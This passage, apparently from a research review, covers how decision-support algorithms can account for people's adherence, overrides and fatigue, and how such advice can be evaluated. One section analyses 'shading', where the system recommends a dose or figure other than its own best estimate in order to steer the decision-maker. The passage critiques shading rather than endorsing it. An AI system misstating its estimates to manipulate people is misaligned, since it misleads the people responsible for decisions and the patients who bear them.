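Even a system with a lot of data can give wrong advice because it lacks one fact. Alibaba's warehouse workers could feel which goods would fold, and the child-protection workers in Allegheny County could read the allegation itself. The assumption is more reasonable for one of the paper's examples, a traffic centre that recommends routes, since the centre has data on congestion across a whole city and the driver sees one road.

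The assumption also determines what the system learns from an override. Suppose the system puts the chance that a machine is failing at 10% and recommends production. The operator repairs it instead, because she has heard a grinding noise that no sensor records. Under the assumption, her decision is evidence about her internal state but not about the condition the machine was in, so the system leaves its estimate at 10%. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that she overrides advice in this way 60% of the time when a machine is failing and 5% of the time when it isn't. The chance that the machine was failing is then

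0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 57%.

A system that ignored this would treat a well-informed operator as unreliable and keep underestimating how often this kind of machine fails.

A designer can drop the assumption by including what the operator has noticed in the model of her internal state. The system's beliefs about her and the machine then depend on each other, so it has to track all 2,000 combinations of their states. The designer also needs to know how often the operator's overrides are right, so someone has to examine the machines.

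### Learning from records of what people did

For a one-off decision, the designer doesn't need to know why people act as they do. Ma and colleagues look for the recommendation r with the lowest expected loss J(r) across the person's possible responses. Cases where the action matches the recommendation cause no difficulty, because the designer needs to know how often drivers brake after advice to brake, but not whether they would have braked anyway.

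In this framework, a server holds records of what people did after each recommendation in a particular situation. The system learns J in rounds. In each round, it picks a recommendation, and the server sends it a random sample of the recorded responses, after adding random noise to each action to protect the people in the records. The system rounds each noisy action to the nearest possible action and calculates the average loss. It combines the results using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates J for every recommendation along with the uncertainty. In the next round, it requests responses to the recommendation that could still turn out to be the best. Finally, it chooses a recommendation whose results look good even on a pessimistic reading of the data.

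The noise would bias the average loss, but the system can correct for it because it knows how the server generates the noise. Suppose there are two actions, a bad one with a loss of 1 and a good one with a loss of 0, and the noise turns each into the other 20% of the time. The system counts a loss of 4/3 whenever it sees the bad action and −1/3 whenever it sees the good one. When the true action is bad, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1, and when it is good, the corrected loss averages 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0. The corrected losses vary more, so the system needs more data. The method needs only the expected loss that follows from each recommendation, so it never estimates the full response distribution.

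The dose example in the previous section used a limit on how often people depart from advice to discard a recommendation without any records. In the general rule, k is that limit, D is the difference between the highest and lowest possible losses, and Δ(r) is the extra loss from r, compared with the best action, if people obey. The designer keeps r only if

(1 − k) × Δ(r) ≤ k × D.

If r fails this test, the harm it does when people follow it outweighs anything it could gain from their behaviour when they don't.

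Ma and colleagues tested the method on simulated drivers. A car travels at 23 metres per second, 35 metres behind another car at the same speed, and a driver-assistance system recommends one of five accelerations from −1 to 1 m/s². If drivers always obeyed, the best advice would be to accelerate at 0.5 m/s². The researchers made up the probabilities of the drivers' responses, and the expected losses in the table for 45%, 65% and 90% agreement follow from those probabilities.

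| Drivers do exactly as advised | Expected loss, advising 0.5 | Expected loss, advising 0 | Options left after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.023 | 0.916 | All five |
| 65% | 0.949 | 0.905 | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 80% | 0.894 | 0.897 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 90% | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.5 |

At 45% or 65%, the system does better to advise a steady speed because of what drivers do when they disobey. In the 45% case, 38.5% of drivers told to accelerate gently instead brake at the hardest rate, while 38.5% of those told to hold their speed accelerate at 1 m/s², which is nearly as good as the best action. The reversal shows that responses can matter, but real drivers may well behave differently, so it doesn't establish that responses matter in traffic.

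Ma and colleagues report that their method outperforms advice that ignores how drivers respond. This is possible only in the first two rows, because in the other two the advice that assumes obedience, 0.5, is already the best. The comparison also used the weakest privacy protection in the study. Differential privacy limits how far changing one record can shift the probability of what the server sends. With the least noise and 45% agreement, one record could multiply a probability by up to about six million, which is hardly any protection. With the most noise the factor was about 1.6, but the recommendations became much worse. The researchers also gave the server 3.2 million synthetic records for each of the five recommendations, all from the same traffic situation, and few hospitals could collect that many for a single kind of patient.

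### Advice that wears people out

The methods above assume that people will keep responding as they did in the records, but advice can change how they respond. *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (Pulick and Mintz, 2025) models a phone app for people recovering from addiction. Each day the app recommends either an easy task, such as reading a reminder about coping with cravings, or a demanding one, such as a long exercise.

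In the model, a number x represents how worn out the patient is. Each completed task adds a cost c, and x shrinks by a fixed proportion every day:

x tomorrow = b × x today + c (if she completes the task).

The chance that she completes a task is e^(−kx), where k is larger for demanding tasks. The table uses the values from one of the paper's examples, where b = 0.9. Demanding tasks have c = 1 and k = 0.8, and easy ones have c = 0.2 and k = 0.7. The table shows the chance that she completes each day's task if she has completed all the previous ones.

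| Day | x after demanding tasks | Chance she does the next one | x after easy tasks | Chance she does the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 45% | 0.20 | 87% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 22% | 0.38 | 77% |
| 4 | 2.71 | 11% | 0.54 | 68% |

If the app recommended only demanding tasks, she would eventually complete about one in five, compared with about half if it recommended only easy ones. A demanding task is worth 1 in this example and an easy one 0.5, so the easy tasks bring slightly more benefit per day. Someone estimating θ from the demanding tasks alone would conclude that this patient rarely follows advice, although the app's choice of tasks is part of the reason.

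The best plan usually mixes easy and demanding tasks, and it depends on the size of the penalty for an easy task. If the penalty is 0.3, the app should recommend demanding tasks while she is fresh and easy ones after that. If it is 0.1, the app should always recommend easy ones. At 0.2 the best plan is stranger, with easy tasks when she is fully rested, demanding ones when she is a little tired and easy ones again when she is exhausted. A system would have to estimate the penalty quite precisely to choose between these plans.

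In that model, a recommendation does her no harm if she ignores it. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, separate the effect of receiving advice from the effect of following it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her capacity for engagement starts at 0 and that half of it carries over to the next day. Each recommendation lowers it by 0.6, and each completed task raises it by 0.8. At 0 she has a 50% chance of following the advice. If she ignores two recommendations in a row, her chance of following the next one falls to 29%, but if she follows both, it rises to 57%. A patient who ignores the first few recommendations can therefore become less engaged because the app keeps sending them.

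The researchers fitted this model to a trial in which 16 office workers received random hourly prompts to stand up or walk, or no prompt, for up to four weeks. The estimates, which are considerably uncertain, suggest that prompts reduced people's later willingness to respond and that following a prompt increased it. Because the researchers randomised the prompts, they could fairly compare workers who received one with workers who did not. But workers chose whether to follow the prompts, so the apparent effect of following one may partly reflect other circumstances, such as an easy afternoon that makes a worker more likely to follow both that prompt and the next.

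Pulick and colleagues then generated 100 synthetic patients from the fitted model and tested a learning algorithm that plans ahead for these effects. They measured regret, which is how far a method falls short of the best possible plan for the same patient, on a scale where random recommendations score about 1. Among the worst-served half of the patients, the algorithm's average regret was 0.13, compared with 0.37 for the next best method. For many of the other patients, simpler methods that don't plan ahead worked about as well. The algorithm's advantage comes partly from the test itself, because the synthetic patients behave exactly as the algorithm assumes. Pulick and colleagues say they used the trial to generate plausible patients, not to test their model against others.

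*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) instead models trust as a response to health outcomes. A system monitors construction workers' health with wearable sensors and recommends breaks, and a worker's trust is the probability that he takes a recommended break. If his health loss after a recommendation is small, he decides the break was unnecessary and his trust falls by a fixed amount. If the loss is large, his trust rises. When the system makes no recommendation, a small loss raises his trust and a large loss lowers it.

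Oddly, this rule lowers a worker's trust when he follows advice that works and raises it when he ignores the advice and his health suffers. Suppose his health loss is 0.2, his trust is 0.5, he considers any health loss below 0.2 small, and each change in trust is 0.1. With the paper's values, a break multiplies his health loss by 0.7 and continuing to work multiplies it by 1.2. If he takes the recommended break, his health loss falls to 0.14 and his trust to 0.4. If he keeps working, his health loss rises to 0.24 and his trust to 0.6. People may sometimes lose trust this way after warnings about disasters that don't happen, but a worker who feels better after a break might equally give the system credit for it.

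In simulations, a policy that looked only two steps ahead often gave sensitive workers no advice at first, and so lost their trust once their health declined. A policy trained over a longer horizon advised them from the start and eventually did better. The system has not yet been tried on real workers.

The models imply different strategies because they disagree about what wears people out.

| Model | What lowers later adherence | What raises it |
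|---|---|---|
| Pulick and Mintz | Completing tasks, especially demanding ones | Rest |
| Pulick and colleagues, as fitted to the office trial | Receiving prompts | Following them |
| Mollabagher and colleagues | Advice that seems unnecessary, or silence when health gets worse | Advice when health is poor, or silence when it is good |

According to Pulick and Mintz, a patient who has just completed three tasks in a row should get a rest, but the model fitted to the office trial suggests that she is now more likely to accept another task. An app provider would need data from its own patients to know which applies to them.

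### A field test in Alibaba's warehouses

All the results for recommendation methods described so far in this section come from simulations. Only one of these ideas, a simpler one, has had a large field test. In the Alibaba warehouse study discussed earlier, Sun and colleagues trained a program to predict which recommended boxes packing workers would reject. When workers were unusually likely to switch to a larger box, the system recommended a different one from the start. Among these orders, the share in which workers switched fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

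The method needs records of past recommendations and choices, which a warehouse collects in great numbers every day. It does not need θ, an internal state or a theory of why workers override recommendations. Part of the fall in non-adherence is automatic, since the system now recommends boxes closer to what workers would have chosen anyway. The fall in packing time is more convincing because it benefits the company directly, although larger boxes may also cost more in cardboard and shipping.

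A hospital could copy the method by changing its recommended doses wherever doctors often override them, and doctors would probably then follow the recommendations more often. But the program learns only which recommendations people reject. It would move the advice towards the doctors' choices whether they know something the system doesn't or are making a mistake. A poor choice of box in a warehouse wastes a little time and cardboard, but a wrong dose can harm a patient, so a hospital would first need evidence about which overrides had been better for patients.

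## When should the system say nothing, offer several options, or advise something it does not judge best?

Alibaba's system changed some of its recommendations, but it still recommended a box for every order. A designer can also have a system give no recommendation in some cases, offer several options, or recommend something other than what it estimates to be best. Experiments suggest that withholding advice helps where people do well on their own, and that offering several options can also help. Advice that misstates the system's estimate performs well in models where users never find out, but it is hard to justify to the person responsible for the decision.

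### Four responses to a recommendation

In the November 2026 version of *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, an algorithm can recommend yes, recommend no, or make no recommendation to a person facing a yes-or-no decision. A hiring manager, for example, could hire or reject an applicant in each of these three cases, which gives eight possible patterns. McLaughlin and Spiess group them into four types.

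| Type | If the algorithm recommends rejecting | If it makes no recommendation | If it recommends hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Her own choice | Her own choice | Her own choice |
| Comply | Rejects | Her own choice | Hires |
| Defy | Hires | Her own choice | Rejects |
| Change | The opposite of her own choice | Her own choice | The opposite of her own choice |

A manager's type describes her response to one applicant, so she may comply in one case and ignore the advice in the next. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that people never move against the advice, which rules out defying and changing. This assumption is reasonable if the algorithm is fairly good. It could fail if the algorithm makes recommendations only about bad applicants, since a manager might then reject anyone it mentions.

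Under this assumption, a recommendation to hire affects only applicants whom the manager would otherwise reject. Suppose that 100 applicants look identical to the algorithm and 60 of them are good. The manager, who has met them, would hire 60, of whom 55 are good, and reject 40, of whom 5 are good. An algorithm deciding alone should hire all 100, because most are good. But advising the manager to hire them can only add people from the 40 she would reject, and 35 of those are bad, so the algorithm should make no recommendation.

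McLaughlin and Spiess split the value of a set of recommendations into two parts. The triage effect is the result if the manager followed every recommendation and, where the system made none, decided as she would without an algorithm. The response effect is the difference made by her departures from that behaviour. It is positive if she overrides bad recommendations and negative if she overrides good ones.

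### A hiring experiment

To test these ideas, McLaughlin and Spiess paid 1,083 people recruited online to judge 25 invented job applicants each. Whether an applicant was good depended on the role (engineering, sales or communications) and on a personality type from A to E. Subjects saw only the role, the algorithm used only the type, and a chart showed subjects how the two combined. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Subjects earned a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct. A person who made perfect use of the role would get 76% of the decisions right, and so would an algorithm that made perfect use of the type.

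Each subject worked either alone or with one of four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Recommendations | Correct if obeyed | Correct in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject A; hire B, C, D and E | 76% | 76.2% |
| Triage | Reject A; hire D and E; nothing for B and C | 75% | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Reject A and E; hire B, C and D | 72% | 81.6% |
| Complementary Triage | Reject A and E; hire D; nothing for B and C | 71% | 80.1% |

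Subjects did worse with Predictive than with any other algorithm, even though its decisions would be the best if the algorithm decided alone. They did best with Complementary, which would get fewer decisions right than Predictive if people always followed its advice.

Type E explains the difference. Three of the five type-E applicants are good, so Predictive recommends hiring all five. But two of the three good applicants are engineers, whom subjects had good reason to hire anyway, and two of the three applicants who aren't engineers are bad. Complementary recommends rejecting type E, which depends on subjects overruling it for the engineers, as they mostly did.

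Withholding advice helps only when people decide well on their own. A perfectly rational person would make only one mistake in 25 with Complementary Triage, but subjects did no better with it than with Complementary. When the algorithm gave no advice, they hired applicants roughly in proportion to the chance that each was good, although they should have hired every sales applicant and no communications applicant.

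The subjects had nobody to answer to, but a real manager might expect trouble if she hired someone against a recommendation to reject. If that fear made her obey, Complementary's score would fall towards 72%, below what the algorithm could achieve alone. The researchers also knew exactly what information the subjects had, which an employer rarely knows about its managers.

### Learning from people's mistakes

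For designers without that knowledge, McLaughlin and Spiess propose a method called learning from mistakes, which needs only a record of what people decided without advice and what the right decision would have been. For each kind of case, the designer recommends acceptance if reversing the rejections would have helped on average, rejection if reversing the acceptances would have, and nothing if neither would. If both would have helped, she picks the recommendation with the larger total gain.

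The table applies this to the subjects who worked alone. Because the two kinds of error are equally bad in this experiment, reversing a group of decisions helps if more than half of them were wrong.

| Type | Good applicants | Good among those subjects rejected | Bad among those subjects hired | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 6% | 43% | None |
| B | 80% | 52% | 7% | Hire |
| C | 80% | 58% | 8% | Hire |
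| D | 100% | 100% | 0% | Hire |
| E | 60% | 53% | 36% | Hire |

An algorithm deciding alone would reject type-A applicants, because 60% of them are bad. But 57% of the type-A applicants whom subjects hired were good, so advice to reject would do more harm than good if people followed it for every type-A applicant. Ordinary training, which uses only outcomes, would not account for this.

The method assumes that people are at least as likely to accept advice that corrects a mistake as advice that would cause one. If they are more than about 1.3 times as likely, recommending rejection for type A becomes worthwhile. If they are more than about four times as likely, the best recommendation for type E switches to rejection, which gives the Complementary algorithm. Researchers can't estimate this ratio from records of unaided decisions, so they could not have used those records to predict which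 algorithm would do best. The records must also include outcomes for rejected applicants, which are usually missing because of the selective labels problem.

Instead of relying on the assumption, a designer can run an experiment that randomly varies the recommendations and, for each kind of case, keep the one that led to the best decisions. When McLaughlin and Spiess applied this procedure to their own data, it selected the Triage algorithm, but subjects who used Triage got 78.8% right, compared with 81.6% for Complementary. The procedure assumes that people respond to a recommendation in the same way whatever the algorithm recommends in other cases, and the two scores suggest that they don't. A recommendation to hire probably carries more weight from an algorithm that rejects two types than from one that rejects only one. A hospital that wants to combine the best parts of several systems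 would therefore have to test the combination as well.

### Advising only when it matters

Even good advice takes time to read, so a system may sometimes do better to say nothing. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds this option to a model much like the adherence-aware MDP. At each step the machine either recommends an action or defers, leaving the person to choose as she usually would. She takes a recommended action with probability θ, and otherwise chooses among the remaining actions in her usual proportions.

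Here θ is the chance that she takes the recommended action, regardless of what she would have done without advice. Advice can therefore make her less likely to choose the right action. If she already chooses it 95% of the time and θ is 0.9, recommending it lowers the chance to 90%. People may not behave this way, but the assumption gives the machine a reason to defer to someone who is doing well. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, by contrast, recommending her habitual action has the same effect as saying nothing.

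Chen and colleagues also subtract a penalty β from the reward for every recommendation. With β = 0.3, the machine advises if advice would raise the expected return by 0.5 and defers if it would raise it by only 0.2. It therefore defers to people who do well unaided and to people who rarely listen. The second case has a drawback that the model does not capture. If a doctor rejects advice for a month, the system will advise her less and have little chance to detect whether she has become more receptive. A designer who finds β hard to choose can instead limit the average number of recommendations per episode (for example, one shift or one patient's stay).

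Their first algorithm is for a designer who knows how the environment works and what the person does by habit, but not θ. It starts by assuming that she follows all advice and computes the best recommendations under that assumption. After each episode, it sets θ for each recommendation to the highest value that is still plausible given her responses. Advice it has rarely tried keeps a high estimate, so the algorithm keeps trying it until she has refused it often enough to lower the estimate. This works because higher adherence never lowers the best achievable return, so an optimistic θ always gives an optimistic return.

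Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of episodes in which the advice falls short of the best by more than ε is at most of the order of

H² × S² × A / ε²,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The comparable limit for a general-purpose algorithm is H times larger. They tested the method on a simple video game with 20 steps, 140 states and three actions, in which a player steers a bird past walls to collect stars. For a shortfall of one star, the formula gives about 24 million games before any constants. It is useful for comparing algorithms but doesn't predict how long learning will take in practice.

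The other main algorithm is for a designer who knows nothing in advance. It first gives advice only to gather data, and can then use that data to compute near-best advice for every value of β. This first phase is acceptable in a game, but a hospital can't give patients doses just to see what happens.

The players in these tests were two programs called Greedy, which went for stars, and Safe, which avoided walls. With β = 0.3, the machine advised Greedy mainly in the parts of the map with walls and Safe mainly in the parts with stars, so it identified where each player needed help. The tests don't show whether people prefer or make better use of less frequent advice, because β builds in that benefit from the start.

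### When showing the advice makes things worse

Advice can also do harm by confusing people, as it did for the radiologists who treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of showing it in a particular case as

chance of error without the advice − chance of error with it.

They prove that the best policy within a fixed budget is to show the advice in the cases where this value is highest, and never where it is negative. These are not necessarily the hardest cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people misjudge one kind of email 40% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the AI, which also often misjudges it. They misjudge another kind 20% of the time alone and 8% with the AI. The system should then show its advice only for the second kind, even though people find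 the first kind harder.

To estimate the value, the researchers needed decisions about the same cases from people who saw the advice and people who didn't. They used two existing sets of such decisions. In one, people classified 1,000 emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, people identified the objects in 1,200 blurred or noisy images.

| | Emails | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Never show the advice | 79% correct | 77% correct |
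| Always show it | 76% correct | 85% correct |
| Show it selectively, at the best budget | 81% correct (budget of 30% of cases) | 86% correct (budget of 90%) |

The gains over the better fixed rule are one or two points, and the table slightly overstates them because it reports the budget that did best on the test cases. For emails, accuracy with larger budgets fell back to just below the level without advice, because the estimates were wrong for some of the additional cases. For images, showing the advice every time works almost as well.

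Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 new participants, in which either the policy or the participant decided when to show the advice. On images, participants did better when the policy decided (80% against 77%). On emails, the two were indistinguishable (82% and 83%). Participants' answers on emails matched advice they had requested 96% of the time and unrequested advice 85% of the time. People may resent or distrust advice they didn't ask for, but the gap could also arise simply because people who request advice have usually already decided they need it.

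### Choosing which facts to show

A system can point to a few facts about the case instead of recommending an action. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that has access to a whole file but can highlight only a limited number of items. Highlighted facts are easy to verify, and a doctor can combine them with what she knows.

How well this works depends on whether the reader draws conclusions from the choice of facts. Suppose an algorithm highlights a patient's blood pressure whenever it judges him to be well, and his temperature whenever it judges him to be ill. A doctor who knows this rule can tell the algorithm's judgment from which measurement it highlights, but a doctor who doesn't know the rule learns only that measurement, which may be normal. Guo and Spiess call readers who draw such conclusions sophisticated and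 those who don't naive. They prove that the best rule for sophisticated readers can be computationally intractable to find and arbitrarily bad for naive readers. They recommend designing for naive readers.

The same problem affects a system that sometimes makes no recommendation. A doctor may read its silence as an all-clear when the system is unsure, so the hospital has to tell her what silence means.

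Guo and Spiess tested their method on data about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, with simulated readers. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the readers' loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts every time. It also beat showing all 43 facts other than the price. Showing fewer facts can work better because individually true facts can mislead. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and a buyer who knows nothing about it would guess $250,000. Hearing about the large garden raises her guess to $300,000, and hearing about the new roof as well raises it to $330,000, because no item in the file reflects the noisy neighbours. An algorithm that knows the price will mention only the garden.

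The model appears to give the algorithm the actual price when it picks the facts, but a real system would have only an estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the system will pick true facts that support a wrong conclusion, and the buyer will be less likely to notice than if she had seen the whole file.

### Offering a set of options

In the image task, the advice was a prediction set, a short list of possible answers built to include the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital has a model that gives a probability to each possible diagnosis, and 99 past patients with known diagnoses.

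1. For each past patient, it notes the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
2. It ranks these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 95th. Say this is 0.10.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.10.

If the model gives a new patient 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 12% for a clot and 3% for bronchitis, the doctor sees the first three. If it gives 96% for pneumonia, she sees only pneumonia. The guarantee holds because a new patient who resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance of being in the top 95 is at least 95%. It holds even if the model is poor, although the lists will then be long and unhelpful.

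A set of possible answers falls between a recommendation and silence. It rules out some answers and leaves the doctor to choose among the rest using her private information, and its length indicates how uncertain the model is. The image data came from Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), whose participants saw such sets and answered correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for people without advice in a separate experiment. That difference is encouraging, but part of it may reflect who took part in each experiment or how it was run.

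A list of possible diagnoses does harm when it omits the right one. Suppose this happens for 5 patients in 100, and the doctor would have diagnosed 3 of those 5 correctly on her own. If she always picks from the list, the list causes 3 mistakes, so it improves her overall accuracy only if it prevents more than 3 mistakes among the other 95 patients. Aiming to include the right diagnosis for 99 patients in 100 would make omissions rarer but the lists longer.

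The guarantee is also an average over all patients. Out of 1,000 patients, the system could cover 98% of the 900 with common conditions and only 68% of the 100 with a rare one, and still reach 95% overall. A doctor who trusted the lists would miss many of the rare cases, so a hospital should check coverage separately for the conditions most dangerous to miss.

Forcing the doctor to choose from the list would also make her responsible for mistakes she could not avoid. In Giacchetta and colleagues' study, participants chose an answer outside the list in about 7–9% of the cases they examined. In another approach, the expert first lists the plausible answers and the AI then revises her list. According to Giacchetta and colleagues, Noorani and colleagues (2026) found that this recovered answers the expert had missed while preserving her correct judgments.

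### Shading the advice

Shading means recommending something other than what the system estimates to be best, to offset the reaction the designer expects. As in the earlier dose examples, the system can moderate its advice if people reject large changes, or exaggerate it if they move only part of the way towards what it recommends.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, work out how far an adviser should exaggerate when the user may also consult an assistant such as ChatGPT. Applied to a doctor choosing a dose, the model has her take a weighted average of her own estimate m, the hospital system's recommendation S and, if she asks for it, the assistant's answer P:

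dose = (m + w × S + v × P) / (1 + w + v).

Her own estimate has weight 1, and w and v are the weights she gives to the hospital's system and the assistant. If she doesn't consult the assistant, v is 0. The hospital can predict P by asking the assistant itself, but doesn't know whether she will ask. If r is the dose it wants her to give and p the chance that she consults the assistant, its best recommendation is

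S = r + (r − m) / w + Δ × (r − P),

where Δ = p × v × (1 + w)² / ( w × [ (1 − p) × (1 + w + v)² + p × (1 + w)² ] ).

The second term offsets her attachment to her own estimate, and the third offsets the assistant's suggestion. Suppose she would give 100 ml, the hospital's system estimates that 200 ml is best, the assistant suggests 150 ml, and both weights are 1.

| How often she asks the assistant | Recommended dose | Dose she gives if she doesn't ask | Dose she gives if she asks |
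|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 300 | 200 | – |
| Half the time | 315 | 208 | 188 |
| Always | 350 | – | 200 |

If the system had recommended 200, the dose it considers best, she would have given 150 in every case. In theory, shading removes most of the error. The remaining error is largest when she consults the assistant some of the time (about 60% with these numbers), because a single recommendation then has to suit both situations.

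The calculation depends on knowing how this particular doctor uses advice. Suppose no assistant is involved, four doctors in five go halfway to the recommendation, and the fifth follows it exactly. If the system recommends 300 ml, the fifth doctor will give 300 ml. Recommending 300 ml is no better than recommending 200 ml on average squared error, and its errors fall entirely on the patients of the doctor who trusted the system. Recommending 250 ml would halve the average squared error, but her patients would still get 50 ml too much, when the honest recommendation of 200 ml would have given them the right dose.

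Liu and Sinchaisri also assume that the doctor takes every recommendation as an honest, if imprecise, estimate. A doctor who notices that the system's recommended doses run high will give them less weight and eventually stop reading them. If w falls from 1 to 0.5, the system has to recommend 400 to get her to choose 200, and if it falls to 0.25, the system has to recommend 600.

An assistant could speed this up by giving her a second figure to compare. In the table's middle row, she would see 315 from the hospital and 150 from the assistant, although the two systems' real estimates differ by only 50. The model treats the assistant only as a rival influence and leaves out the possibility that she would ask why the figures differ, so it doesn't show whether consulting an assistant exposes shading. But a gap that size would make many doctors suspicious.

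The adviser's target r may reflect the institution's own objectives, as Liu and Sinchaisri note, rather than what is best for the patient. An insurer could use the same formula to calculate how far to understate the length of a nursing-home stay, and the employee reading the estimate would see no difference.

The decision-maker's responsibility makes all this worse, because she needs the system's actual estimate to explain her decision to the patient and perhaps to a court. Suppose the system estimates that 200 is the best dose but recommends 300, she gives 200, and the patient dies. The record shows an override, which jurors tend to hold against a doctor, even though she and the system agreed on the dose. The EU's AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to let overseers interpret the output correctly, which is hard if the number on the screen is not the system's estimate.

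Liu and Sinchaisri consider an alternative in which the system keeps recommending 200 and the hospital pays to raise the doctor's trust in it. If w rose from 1 to 4, she would give 180 instead of 150 without an exaggerated recommendation. This is better than shading if the hospital raises her trust by showing her the system's record, but branding, which Liu and Sinchaisri also mention, may lead her to trust the system more than it deserves.

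### What people say they want

The strongest argument for shading is that advice does no good if the person ignores it. If a sedentary patient would ignore advice to run, his doctor does her job well by telling him to walk for ten minutes a day.

Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, asked people online which of two kinds of advice an app should display. In one version, 15% of users would follow the demanding advice and 90% of those would reach their goal, while 90% would follow the easier advice and 15% of those would reach it. The researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding. Of the remaining 817, 81% preferred the demanding advice. The share ranged from 74% for healthier living and for training for a race to 90% for finding a route to the airport. It was about the same whether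 participants answered as the app's developer, as a user, or as someone judging which advice was more ethical.

Many people who chose the demanding advice said that an app should help a committed user succeed, and that following the advice was up to the individual. Those who chose the easier advice often said that partial progress for many people was worth more than full success for a few. Nobody gave that reason in the airport scenario, where a traveller either catches the flight or misses it.

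This supports unshaded advice less strongly than it seems to. Since 15% of 90% equals 90% of 15%, both kinds of advice would get about 14% of users to their goal, so Dove and colleagues didn't ask anyone to accept worse results for the sake of better advice. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and none involved a professional deciding for somebody else.

### Adapting the advice openly

A useful test is whether the advice would still work if the decision-maker knew how the designer had chosen it. The exaggerated dose fails because a doctor who knew that the system had added 100 ml would subtract it. The Complementary algorithm passes because its advantage didn't depend on hiding anything. It recommended rejecting type-E applicants, most of whom were good, but subjects could see a table of its recommendations for each personality type. The experiment's results were also clearer among subjects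 who correctly answered questions about how their algorithm worked.

A designer can let people's likely responses affect which cases get a recommendation, and even which action the system recommends, as long as she tells them the rule. But those responses shouldn't affect the estimates the system displays. Showing a 40% risk when the system has calculated 25% misinforms the person who has to weigh that risk, however good the intention.

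Another honest option is to show both the action the system estimates to be best and an easier one that the decision-maker is more likely to accept. In the earlier dose example, doctors accepted the right increase of 10 units 40% of the time and an increase of 6 units 90% of the time, so advising 6 gave better results. Suppose the system shows both, and says that 10 is its best estimate and that 6 would bring most of the benefit. If the doctors who would have accepted 10 still choose it, and the others who would have accepted 6 choose that, the expected cost is

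0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 16 + 0.1 × 100 = 18.

If all of them settle for 6, the cost is 24.4, the same as with shaded advice. Showing both doses is therefore at least as good as shading if the acceptance rates carry over. The rates may not carry over, because doctors might find two numbers confusing, or reject both when they see that the easier dose is a compromise. A hospital could test this by randomly varying which version its doctors see.

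## How can one test whether advice improves the decisions actually taken?

Randomly varying what doctors see is also the best way to find out whether a system's advice improves their decisions. Developers often test the algorithm on its own instead, which doesn't show how its advice affects those decisions.

### Testing the algorithm without the person

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about a risk instrument: how well it predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A favourable answer to one doesn't guarantee a favourable answer to the next, since judges may ignore an accurate instrument or already know the information it provides.

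Most published tests address only the first question. They often report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the instrument gives a higher score to a random defendant who misbehaved than to a random one who didn't. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect instrument scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review by Desmarais and colleagues (2021) that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, can mislead even about how well an instrument predicts. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, an instrument that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

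Other tests score the algorithm by how often it matches what people chose in the past. Suppose doctors chose the right treatment for 80 of 100 patients. A system that copies them, mistakes included, agrees with them 100 times, while a perfect system agrees only 80 times. Measuring agreement with past choices can help a hospital spot bizarre recommendations, but the score falls each time the system corrects a doctor's mistake.

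### Outcomes that the decision hides

Scoring decisions by their results avoids that problem but is subject to the selective labels problem, since nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released.

| | Released | Detained |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court if released | Mistake, and the court sees it | Correct, but nobody can tell |
| Would come to court if released | Correct, and the court sees it | Mistake, but nobody can tell |

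Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss court. She has made at least 14 mistakes, and as many as 44 if everyone she detained would have turned up. Counting only visible mistakes would favour detention, because a judge who detained everybody would have no visible ones. The underlying difficulty is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that evaluators want to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

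### Offering advice and following it

The effect of offering advice is the difference in outcomes between cases where the decision-maker could see the advice, even if she ignored it, and cases where she couldn't. A hospital deciding whether to install a system needs this figure, because installing it offers doctors advice without requiring them to follow it.

The effect of following advice is the difference it makes in the cases where it changes a clinician's choice. Comparing the patients for whom she followed the advice with those for whom she overrode it does not measure this effect. If she overrides mostly for the sickest patients, those patients may do worse than the others even if every override helped them.

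Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, estimate it from a randomised trial instead:

effect of following = (difference in outcomes) / (difference in agreement).

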